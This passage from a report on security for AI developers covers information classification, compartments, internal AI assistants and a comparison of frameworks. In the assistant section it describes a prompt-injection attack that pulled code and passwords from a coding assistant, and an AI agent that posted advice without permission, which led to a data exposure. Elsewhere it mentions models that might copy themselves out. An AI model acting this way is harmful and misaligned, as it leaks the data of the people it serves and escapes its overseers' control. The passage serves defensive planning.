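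Old recordings don't matter for signatures, but an attacker who could forge a signature could pass off malicious software as a genuine update. Some hardware checks the first software it runs using a signature method that the manufacturer has built in permanently. This may be one reason the NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A developer ordering servers should ask whether the supplier can change the signature method after delivery.

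The developer has to know where it uses the old algorithms before it changes anything. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA tells operators in its guidance to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used on websites. The guidance is mainly for classified and military networks, but companies need to search just as much, because old encryption may be inside their door controllers, backup systems and suppliers' software.

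The new algorithms may not last either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though it affected no production systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them. A company that spends the next six months hard-coding new algorithms into its programs may have to do the work again.

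Anthropic and OpenAI also have to keep their methods of attack secret. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A mathematical method may be short enough to fit within any upload limit, so keeping it secret depends largely on the people who know it.

### What ICT security cannot see

When a trusted engineer copies a file she has permission to copy, the log shows a normal event. Monitoring can flag an unusual amount or time of day, but someone who knows the rules can stay within them. Requiring a second person's approval helps if the approver understands the request and doesn't approve everything by habit. RAND's researchers were particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people, such as administrators or lawyers, bypass the usual controls for compliance work or in an emergency. Some of these people have little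 technical training, and an attacker who deceives one of them may gain more than by deceiving an engineer.

Conversations leave no record on the network either, so the company may first suspect a leak when a competitor releases a model that uses the same technique.

A stolen server stops responding, but so does one with a failed power supply, so the theft can be mistaken for a fault. Tampered equipment may show no sign, because a hidden chip or altered firmware can operate beneath the software that checks for intruders. If a keylogger in a keyboard cable captures an employee's password, the attacker's later login appears under that employee's name.

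Other departments often have evidence that the ICT team lacks. If an administrator logs in at a keyboard inside the data centre an hour after his badge record shows him leaving, something is wrong. The ICT team can spot this only if the physical security team shares its badge records.

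## Information security: who may know what

ICT staff can restrict a folder only after somebody has decided who should be able to open it. That decision belongs to information security, which also sets the rules for the same content on paper, in chat messages and in conversation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rate each kind of information by the harm its loss would do.
2. Label it.
3. Decide who needs it.
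4. Set rules for handling it.
5. Destroy copies that nobody needs any more.

The order matters because staff can't follow a handling rule if they don't know which documents it covers.

### Rating and labelling

A company can rate how sensitive a piece of information is by asking what it would let a rival or a hostile state do that they can't do now. For a training technique, the answer depends on how much computing power it would save, how soon others will find it anyway, and whether it would make a dangerous capability easier to build.

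Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a formal scheme at ISL3 that considers both competitive harm and security risk. They suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted". A developer might apply them like this:

| Label | Harm if it leaks | Example | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Minor | Notes on a method that others have published | All staff |
| Restricted | A rival saves weeks of work | Results of one failed experiment | The team, and others with a reason |
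| Highly restricted | A rival saves months, or a state gains a dangerous capability | A complete training recipe | Named people only |

Failed experiments also need labels, which are easy to forget. RAND's analysis of its 2025 workshop treated knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight, and a list of 50 abandoned approaches could save a rival from trying any of them. The list needs a higher label than any single result in it, just as ten harmless notes need a higher label together if each gives one setting of a secret recipe.

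People tend to label their own documents too high, because nobody blames them for caution. If 90 percent of documents are "highly restricted", staff can't tell which ones matter and will probably ignore the label. Each label should therefore have a review date. Once a rival has published the technique a document describes, the company can lower the label and stop paying for the stricter protection.

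### Documents, chat, meetings and publications

At ISL3, staff keep sensitive documents in secure repositories, watermark them and print as little as possible. Files also have a machine-readable tag, so the operating system can block users from saving a restricted file to an unapproved folder or copying it to a personal cloud account. This prevents many accidental leaks, but an insider can still photograph the screen.

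ISL4 adds ways to trace a leak. Each recipient gets a slightly different copy of a critical document, so a leaked copy points to the person who had it. The company can also set a canary trap by planting altered versions of a training recipe and watching for them to appear outside the company. But two recipients can find the differences by comparing their copies. A researcher who trusts a false setting could also waste weeks on it, so the company should alter only details that nobody will use.

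Chat is harder to control because people use it to get quick answers. ISL2 bans sharing sensitive insights through text messages, personal email and messaging apps that the company doesn't manage. But an approved app doesn't help much if the channel has too many members. Encryption protects a message on its way to the channel, but everyone in the channel can then read it, often including people who join a year later. A company can limit each sensitive channel to the people who have access to the project's files. It can also delete old messages automatically, unless the law requires it to keep them.

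A meeting's invitation list determines who has access to what is said there. Automatic transcripts need particular care because they record in writing what the speakers may have deliberately kept unwritten. Access to executive meetings is hard to restrict because they cover so many subjects. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), conversations in the bugged room covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government. One precaution is to group the agenda by project and let people leave when their part is over.

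At ISL4, reviewers check papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. They have to consider what a knowledgeable rival could infer from the text as well as what it states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to work out part of a model's architecture from its response times or published benchmark results.

At ISL4, working copies expire at a set time or when a project ends, which is more reliable than depending on someone to remember to destroy them. Security logs are an exception. The company writes them to media that nobody can erase, so it may keep the record of who read a document for much longer than the document itself.

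### How the number of people changes the risk

Suppose each person who knows a technique has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any one year, by accident or on purpose. Each person then has a 0.999 chance of keeping it secret that year. If one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely, the chance that all *n* people keep the secret is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

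| People who know | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |

If each person on the access list has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, a company with 1,000 people on the list should expect about one leak a year, even though each person is very reliable. The 0.1 percent is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one.

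Staff share managers, grievances and chat channels, so their leaks are unlikely to be fully independent and will tend to cluster. For the same average risk per person, clustering makes a year without leaks more likely than the table shows, but it also makes several leaks in one year more likely. If all 1,000 people leaked together or not at all, the chance of any leak in a year would be only 0.1 percent.

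The formula also uses the same risk for everyone. If a company cuts the list from 1,000 to 100, the people who remain are probably those who understand the technique best, and recruiters will concentrate on them. If that raises each person's risk to 0.5 percent, the yearly chance of a leak is 39 percent instead of 10 percent. The shorter list still reduces the chance of a leak, but by less than the table suggests.

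The calculation also helps explain what a company gains by dividing its secrets. Suppose it has ten techniques and 1,000 researchers, and a different group of 100 knows each technique. The chance that at least one technique leaks in a year is still 63 percent, but a single leaker can now give away only one technique instead of all ten.

All of this depends on an accurate count of who can read the information. A project team of 30 may have several hundred readers once the company includes administrators, executives and everyone in an old chat channel.

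### Compartments from ISL2 to ISL5

A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it. Labels alone don't limit access in this way, because two researchers may both be trusted with highly restricted material and have no reason to read each other's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to draw its own boundaries, but suggest, for example, separating research prototypes from production systems, or techniques that improve AI in general from those specific to dangerous capabilities.

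They illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a cheaper training recipe. Dr. Chen, who selects training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

| Level | How the company separates teams | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker gains |
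|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't; any employee can open any team's files | The full recipe | Every team's insights, from one stolen login |
| ISL2 | Managers share only with those who need to know | A summary | Her team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | Formal lists, enforced by software | A summary without the techniques, through a monitored channel | The same, but requests to many compartments raise an alarm |
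| ISL4 | Different encryption keys for each compartment | A traceable summary, after two people approve it | Nothing more about the recipe, even with control of all her team's servers |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary that two people deliver on removable media | No digital route to the other compartment |

ISL2 depends on managers' judgement. The training team's leader sends Dr. Chen a summary because she doesn't need the recipe, but a leader in a hurry might send the whole file.

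At ISL3, the company records what each compartment contains and lists the people authorised to enter it. It gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about the subject, such as ALPINE for the training recipe, so staff can request access or sign a non-disclosure agreement without naming the secret. Access software follows the list, so deleting a name ends that person's access on every connected system. RAND's overview of ISL2 includes authorisation lists, but its detailed descriptions place them at ISL3, so anyone assessing a company that says it meets ISL2 should ask whether it has them.

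An administrator who controls the access software could still add a name to the list. ISL4 reduces this risk by giving each compartment its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them. The operating system also tracks material copied from restricted files. If Dr. Chen pastes a paragraph of the summary into her own report, the report inherits the summary's restrictions. The operating system can't track the paragraph if she retypes it on another machine.

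At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who may handle requests but not see technical content. Staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one at a time, and may have to wait out a cooling-off period before joining another. An adversary who wants everything therefore has to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each building.

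The workshop's experts strongly agreed in principle that insights need to be compartmentalized, but Dr. Chen's story is a favourable case for this principle because the training team can answer her question without revealing the recipe. If she had asked why the recipe fails on certain data, any useful answer might have revealed how it works.

### OpenAI's shared code and notes

OpenAI's staff reportedly had much wider access than the higher levels would allow. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Staff told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

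One of their concerns was that a single repository held most of OpenAI's code. In AsiaOne's fuller version of the story, they add that the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

After a breach at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote a memo to the board saying the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later dismissed him and said the memo was not the reason.

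OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights or other critical details of its models. It has also begun a wider effort to secure its internal systems.

Both accounts could be true, because "much of" the most sensitive work is not all of it, and useful techniques may appear in code that nobody thought sensitive. But the five people are anonymous, and the story describes the note-keeping as a past practice. The story is good evidence that staff had wide access for years, but it doesn't establish that anyone stole a technique that way.

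A shared repository makes need-to-know hard to enforce. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company can't hide one folder from someone who may read the rest. The company can require a colleague's approval for code changes, but this doesn't limit who can read the code.

The company therefore has to move secret code into a separate repository. The drawback is that engineers can no longer change a common component and everything that depends on it in one step. A reasonable compromise is to move out only the parts that would help a rival and leave ordinary tools in the shared repository.

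### Internal AI assistants

An AI assistant with broad access can give employees information the company has restricted to other teams, without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose Dr. Chen's company lets its assistant search every team's files. She can't open the training team's folder, but she can ask the assistant how the new training recipe works. The assistant searches the folder with its own permissions and writes her an explanation. The folder's log may record the assistant's access but not Dr. Chen's question.

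An AI assistant should search only documents that the person asking may read. The search tool should check the user's current permissions before it passes any document to the model. Instructing the model not to reveal restricted documents is a much weaker protection, because users may find a wording that gets around the instruction. If several people share a conversation with the assistant, it should use only documents that all of them may open. Saved answers need the same restrictions as the documents they draw on.

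This doesn't work for material the model learned in training, because the model may repeat that material without opening a file. ISL2 therefore calls for a review before anyone trains a customer-facing model on highly sensitive insights, and limits such training to models that stay within the same security boundary. Within the company, an assistant trained on the training team's recipe should likewise serve only people in the ALPINE compartment.

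Some assistants act as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group told Plumb that companies should start with the credential an agent uses and find out what the agent can read, change and connect to with it. He also recommends giving the agent a separate account with narrow permissions and credentials that soon expire. The separate account makes the agent's actions visible in the logs, but the agent should still have no more access than the person who set the task.

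Limiting an assistant to the files its user may read doesn't prevent every leak. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that extracted source code and passwords from private repositories. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads. A permission check won't stop the assistant from reading files that the victim is allowed to read, so the company also has to restrict where the assistant can send data.

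Permission checks also don't protect documents that are open to everyone. The OpenAI engineer charged in the recording case allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing cited by AsiaOne. If all staff could already read those documents, the tool made them easier to find without bypassing any permission check. Before connecting an assistant to its files, a company should look for sensitive documents that are safe mainly because nobody knows where they are.

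An assistant can also expose data through bad advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a case in which a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission, and an employee who followed its advice exposed large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Having a second person review the change might have prevented this. Narrower reading permissions for the agent might not have, since a person made the change.

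### The cost to research

Compartments make it harder for researchers to combine ideas. A laboratory with ten compartments has 45 pairs of them, and in any pair, an idea from one compartment might improve the work in the other. A researcher who belongs to two compartments can notice connections in only one of those pairs. If everyone belongs to a single compartment, nobody can notice any of these connections without a summary from another team, and people rarely request summaries of work they don't know exists. A team may also repeat an experiment that has already failed in another compartment.

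Approvals take time as well. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a month for information from another compartment. If writing, checking and approving a summary for each request takes other people three hours, the total is 1,200 hours a month, or seven to eight full-time jobs. The people best able to write the summaries are the researchers whose time is most valuable. The researcher who asked has to wait, and may decide without the answer.

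Secrecy also reduces publication, which can make it harder to hire researchers who want public credit and leaves fewer outsiders to find mistakes. Many of the valuable insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use as examples come from published papers, including the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They note that a thief who had obtained this technique before publication would have gained a lasting advantage. But it also makes models follow instructions better, and keeping it secret would have withheld that benefit from everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should publish.

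Compartments can also hide problems from the people who should find them. A safety researcher who can't see how a model was trained may miss the cause of its bad behaviour, and an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the project is dangerous. Some safety staff therefore need access across compartments, even though this makes them attractive targets.

A company can reduce these drawbacks by drawing boundaries where few people need to cross them. It could count the requests between teams for a few months before making the compartments formal. If two teams ask each other for help every day, putting them in one compartment may be safer than separating them, because people usually break rules that keep them from doing their jobs.

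## What published frameworks require in each domain

Most organisations start from a published framework when they design their security measures, often because a customer or regulator has named one. The choice matters because many frameworks written for AI describe in detail how to protect computers but have little or nothing on buildings and staff.

### The main texts

Some of the most useful frameworks are not specific to AI. ISO 22340 is a guide to organising protective security as a whole. Auditors use ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) to certify how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains the controls in ISO/IEC 27001. Most Australian government departments and agencies must follow the country's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF).

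Other frameworks deal specifically with AI:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing AI responsibly, with security as one concern among many.
- The Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) at NIST, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST now calls it the Cyber SI Profile, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* web page lists it as under review after public comments.
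- Britain's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is a voluntary code with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, based a standard on it, now numbered EN 304 223.
- IPU's *Security management* is a guideline for parliaments that use AI, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments.
- Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, examine threats to AI data centres.
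- The AI Controls Matrix covers 18 areas of security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how companies that train models should apply it.
- The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is for developers that expect attacks by the most capable states.

Separate rules also apply to developers of the most capable models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

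### Coverage by domain

In the table, "detailed" means the text gives specific measures that a specialist team could implement. "Mentioned" means the text names the domain, outlines it or gives only a few basic measures. "Absent" means the text has no measures for the domain, even if it assumes another security programme will supply them.

| Framework | Physical | Personnel | ICT | Information | Governance |
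|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | | |
| ISO 22340 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| Australia's PSPF | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| **For AI systems** | | | | | |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed |
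| UK Code and ETSI standard | Absent | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| IPU guideline | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| NIST data centre draft | Absent | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| AI Controls Matrix | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| SL5 draft | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| **For frontier developers** | | | | | |
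| EU Code of Practice | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed |
| California's SB 53 | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |

Six of the seven frameworks for AI systems cover ICT security in detail. Only the AI Controls Matrix and the SL5 draft do the same for physical and personnel security, and only the matrix does so for information security.

Some of these marks required judgement, particularly when choosing between "mentioned" and "detailed". The marks reflect how much a text covers, not how strong its measures are. A company could satisfy the AI Controls Matrix, which has a full row, with defences that would not stop a leading state.

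### Physical security

AI frameworks omit physical security entirely more often than any other domain. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an organisation to document the computing resources its AI uses, but not to guard them. The British code's principle on securing infrastructure covers access rights, interfaces and separate development environments. Both rely on the organisation's general security programme for physical measures such as doors and fences.

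The NIST data centre draft (Guo and Tomlinson) is the easiest to misread. It covers only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage, and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. But it also uses "AI data center" as shorthand for the computing environment, so a supplier could truthfully say that its AI data centre follows the draft even if the site has no perimeter fence.

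The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, expects that the final version may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. A buyer who puts it in a contract should add separate terms for the building and the people who work there.

The Cyber AI Profile takes its structure from the Cybersecurity Framework, which contains a few broad outcomes on physical access and environmental threats. For example, an organisation should manage and monitor physical access in proportion to the risk. That goal is reasonable but too general to guide specific decisions, such as where to put an alarm.

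IPU gives parliaments a short list of physical controls. Only authorised people should reach the AI system, sensitive areas need visitor management, and the computer room needs at least two ways to allow access, presumably meaning two checks, such as a card and a PIN. The other controls cover fire and climate. The list is a sensible start for a parliament's server room, but it omits equipment disposal and the offices where staff discuss sensitive work.

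Even frameworks with detailed physical controls may not cover signals that leak from equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against these signals, except for classified sites. A developer that needs shielded rooms will have to get the specification from the SL5 draft or from the government standards it cites.

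### Personnel security

Most AI frameworks include a provision about staff, but it usually covers training. The British code calls for staff to understand AI security threats. ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff, but competence is a matter of skill rather than trustworthiness, so the table marks personnel security as absent for that standard. Neither document includes an identity check for applicants.

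The IPU guideline does not include staff screening, a basic part of personnel security, so a parliament could implement every control in it and still hire someone under a false name. One of its four groups is called "human controls", but this group consists of training, role-based access to systems, which is largely a computer setting, and the monitoring and reporting of incidents.

The NIST data centre draft names insiders as a threat, although it leaves personnel to another project. According to Wiley Rein, it recommends that a person take part in critical operations, such as putting a model into production. This helps if the person is honest. The Cyber AI Profile again inherits a broad outcome from the Cybersecurity Framework, that human resources practices should include cybersecurity, but doesn't specify which checks that requires.

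ISO/IEC 27001 is more specific, with eight people controls that include background checks before and during employment, confidentiality agreements, a disciplinary process and duties that continue after someone leaves. They don't include compulsory holidays, reports of suspicious foreign contacts or limits on travel. A developer worried about state recruiters would need to add those.

### Information security

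AI frameworks usually focus more on data than on knowledge. One example is *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) that draws mainly on the ETSI standard. It asks organisations to keep a record of their datasets, models, prompts and software libraries, with an owner and a version history for each. This record helps them find tampering and trace the cause of a failure, but it doesn't cover which techniques a researcher may describe at a conference.

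This gap makes sense for the intended readers. An Irish government department that runs a chatbot has personal data to protect, but it probably has no secret training recipe. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* illustrates the British code with organisations such as a hospital with an appointment chatbot, a firm that trains a fraud detector, and a company that builds a large language model. The same 13 principles must suit them all. Only the language model company is likely to have algorithmic insights that a foreign state would want, and it would need to look elsewhere for rules on compartments.

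The other AI frameworks marked "mentioned" have similar limits, and none would lead a company to label a document such as a list of failed experiments. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the quality and origin of data. The IPU guideline recommends removing personal details from datasets and making agreements before sharing them, but has no scheme for classifying documents. The NIST data centre draft treats the origin and use of training data as a major challenge.

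### Governance of AI and governance of security

ISO/IEC 42001 gets a "detailed" mark for governance because it requires policies, defined responsibilities, impact assessments and management reviews. But it covers AI as a whole, including fairness and effects on society. The person responsible for AI under the standard may have no authority over the guards or the hiring department. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore govern its AI well and still have weak governance of security.

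The Cyber AI Profile is closer to what a security director needs, because the Cybersecurity Framework it is based on has a governance function that covers roles, policy, oversight and supplier risk. The profile concerns cybersecurity, so a company would have to extend it to physical security and staff vetting.

The British code, the IPU guideline and the NIST data centre draft have less on governance. The code covers risk management and human responsibility for AI systems, the guideline gives short instructions on policies, risk assessment and incident response, and the draft calls for human involvement in governance decisions. None specifies how to divide a budget between domains or who settles disputes between them.

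### What the general frameworks add, and what they lack

ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls in an annex: 37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological. These groups don't correspond exactly to the security domains. The organisational controls, for example, cover suppliers as well as most of information security in the narrow sense, such as classifying and labelling information.

A certified company doesn't have to apply all 93 controls. It must compare its own controls with the annex and record which ones it uses, but may exclude a control if it gives a reason. It also chooses which part of the organisation the certificate covers, so a developer could certify its customer service platform and leave out the research cluster that holds the weights. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore ask for its scope and for the list of controls, which the standard calls the Statement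 of Applicability.

ISO/IEC 27001 also lets each company decide how strong its controls should be, based on its own risk assessment. Two certified companies can both control entry to their buildings, one with a receptionist and the other with guards and airlocks. RAND's levels are useful here because, unlike ISO/IEC 27001, they start from a named grade of attacker. ISO/IEC 27001 is also a general standard, so it has no controls for problems specific to AI, such as distillation or poisoned training data.

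The PSPF is more prescriptive. It uses fixed classification labels, a series of physical security zones and several levels of security clearance. A private AI company can't grant clearances, but it can still use the PSPF as a model, particularly for connecting a document's label to the room that holds it and the people who may read it.

The PSPF relies on a separate Information Security Manual for technical detail, and that manual gained controls for AI in June 2026, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. The new controls are not part of the Essential Eight, a short list of basic technical measures that many Australian organisations use to judge their progress. An agency could therefore score well on the Essential Eight without applying any of the AI controls.

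ISO 22340 is the best general text for deciding how the domains should fit together. It offers guidance on policies, processes and types of control, so it can help a company notice that nobody is responsible for personnel security. The company then needs a more detailed source to decide what its vetting should include.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft has the most demanding physical and personnel measures in the table. It would put every system with network access to protected information inside a "Red Zone", built to the applicable parts of the US standard for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are generally forbidden, and all equipment must use wired connections. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers.

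A developer needs more or less of the intelligence standard depending on the threats it wants to guard against. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish a developer concerned only with the theft of weights and encryption keys from one also concerned with sabotage, misbehaving AI or the loss of algorithmic insights. A developer should decide which threats concern it before it commissions a building.

For staff, the draft has five sensitivity levels:

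| Measure | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | A detailed disclosure form modelled on the US government's | Also verified interviews with the person and their referees, at levels 4 and 5 |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months at level 1 | Every 13 months at level 5 |
| Obligations | A non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring, at levels 1 and 2 | Reports of foreign contacts from level 3, notice of travel from level 4, restrictions after leaving at level 5 |
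| Entry to Red Zones | Only with a constant escort, up to and including level 4 | Without an escort at level 5, but always with a second authorised person |

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting, however thorough, may not be enough against a leading state. They list this among their main open questions and suggest that companies may need government help.

The draft is less complete than it appears in the table. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is an overlay, a list of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of controls, NIST's SP 800-53. The draft selects controls from only ten of the catalogue's 20 families. The ten it leaves out include incident response, contingency planning, security training, audit logs and the handling of storage media.

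Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to publish a detailed mapping to one used by the US Department of Defense. Until they do, a developer has to do that mapping itself. Information security is marked "mentioned" for a similar reason, because the draft contains strict rules on data entering the protected network and on access to weights, but no general scheme for rating and labelling documents. On governance, the draft requires an insider threat programme that brings together several departments, and makes the chief security officer or a site manager responsible for approving Red Zones, but it doesn't describe how to run security as a whole.

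The draft treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specific to that threat. It also requires screening outside data for poisoning and other attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Rules for frontier developers

The security measures in the EU Code of Practice apply to providers whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. These providers must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. An appendix recommends measures, but providers may use others that achieve the same objectives.

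Most of these measures are in ICT security. They include multi-factor login, prompt patching, strong encryption of the weights, a register of every device that holds a copy, and narrow access interfaces. For physical security, the Code recommends limiting entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, with inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

The part on insiders has two measures for people and two for AI. The company should check the background of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. It should also confine models so they can't copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering. This is better than what most of the AI frameworks require, but it lacks measures for travel, job rotation or departure like those in RAND's higher levels.

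The Code's governance rules are detailed because they assign responsibility at several levels of the company for systemic risk, of which security is only one part. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one.

SB 53 is much less specific. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe its internal governance. The law doesn't specify which controls are needed, and since the security clause refers to cybersecurity, a framework could apparently comply without mentioning guards or vetting.

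The law requires the company to follow what it publishes, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes published promises more credible, but it may also encourage companies to promise less. For example, a lawyer reviewing a draft has good reason to replace "we screen all contractors every year" with "we take appropriate measures".

The Code and SB 53 both focus on protecting model weights and do little to protect algorithmic insights. Regulators worry mainly that someone will steal a dangerous model and use it, while the loss of a cheaper training method seems more like a business problem for the company. A developer could comply with both and still let every employee read its most valuable techniques.

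### The developers' own frameworks

The large developers' frameworks are hard to mark by domain because they mostly set goals or levels and leave the measures to internal documents.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends at least RAND's level 2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it lists, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Using RAND's levels is an efficient way to cover all the domains. But level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, so for many models the recommendation includes little personnel security.

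The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security once a model reaches a capability threshold it calls "High". Its security measures include threat modelling, layered defence, limited access, supply chain checks, monitoring and outside audits. Most of these measures fall under ICT security and governance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four main parts, none of which is a catalogue of security controls: recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. To learn how the company protects its weights, a reader also needs its risk reports, which it may redact before publication. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model during internal use. Such a model is a different threat from a burglar or a foreign intelligence service,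 even if some of the same controls work against all three.

These documents change quickly. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and lists version 3.4 as effective from 8 July, making five versions in less than five months. An assessment of a company's commitments should give the version and date, because a promise in one version may be missing from the next.

### A supplement or a self-contained framework

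A security framework for AI can be a supplement, which adds AI measures to an organisation's existing general security programme, or a self-contained framework, which tries to cover everything in one document.

The main recommendation of an early framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to treat AI security as a supplement to existing ICT security. Polemi and Praça (2023) wrote the framework, *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI*, while the AI Act was still a proposal, and they expected its technical standards to arrive late. They proposed three layers. The bottom layer is ordinary security for the computers and networks that host the AI, the middle layer deals with AI threats such as poisoned data, and the top layer adds measures for a particular sector, such as energy or health.

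NIST says it is developing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI, which it intends organisations to use with their existing controls. DHInsights lists five uses that the overlays will address: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In practice, an overlay's coverage depends on the controls already in place, and organisations may adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A company's claim to follow the overlays is therefore weak evidence of its physical or personnel security.

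The case for a supplement is strong because most attacks on AI companies are ordinary. Only five of the 44 routes to algorithmic insights in RAND's 2026 catalogue belong to its AI-specific category. The other 39 include stolen passwords, bribes and burglary, which security specialists have dealt with for decades. A company that wrote new AI rules for all of these would duplicate work and might end up with two policies for the same risk.

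The AI Controls Matrix is a self-contained alternative, with 18 areas that include data centre security and human resources as well as the protection of models. It calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. A company without a security programme can start from it instead of assembling several documents. But much of it isn't specific to AI. In the Cloud Security Alliance's chapter on audits, for example, the guidance for companies that train models mostly repeats the guidance for every other type of provider. A company with a good ISO/IEC 27001 programme would have to read a lot to find what is new.

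A self-contained framework can also have gaps. A small parliament may reasonably treat the IPU guideline's four groups of controls as a complete programme, but it would then have no staff screening or rules for classifying documents, and no other programme to supply them.

Supplementary standards fail when the security programme beneath them is missing or too narrow. Suppose a start-up with 40 employees adopts the ETSI standard because a customer asked for it. A year later it has a threat model, records of its training data and a tested way to withdraw a faulty model, but it has never screened a contractor, and former employees still have working badges. The standard was not meant to cover screening or badges, and the start-up had nothing else that did.

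NCSC-IE tries to prevent this by telling public bodies to apply its guidelines within a broader cybersecurity framework called CyFun, and it publishes a mapping between the two. Other supplements would be more useful if they named the framework they build on as clearly.

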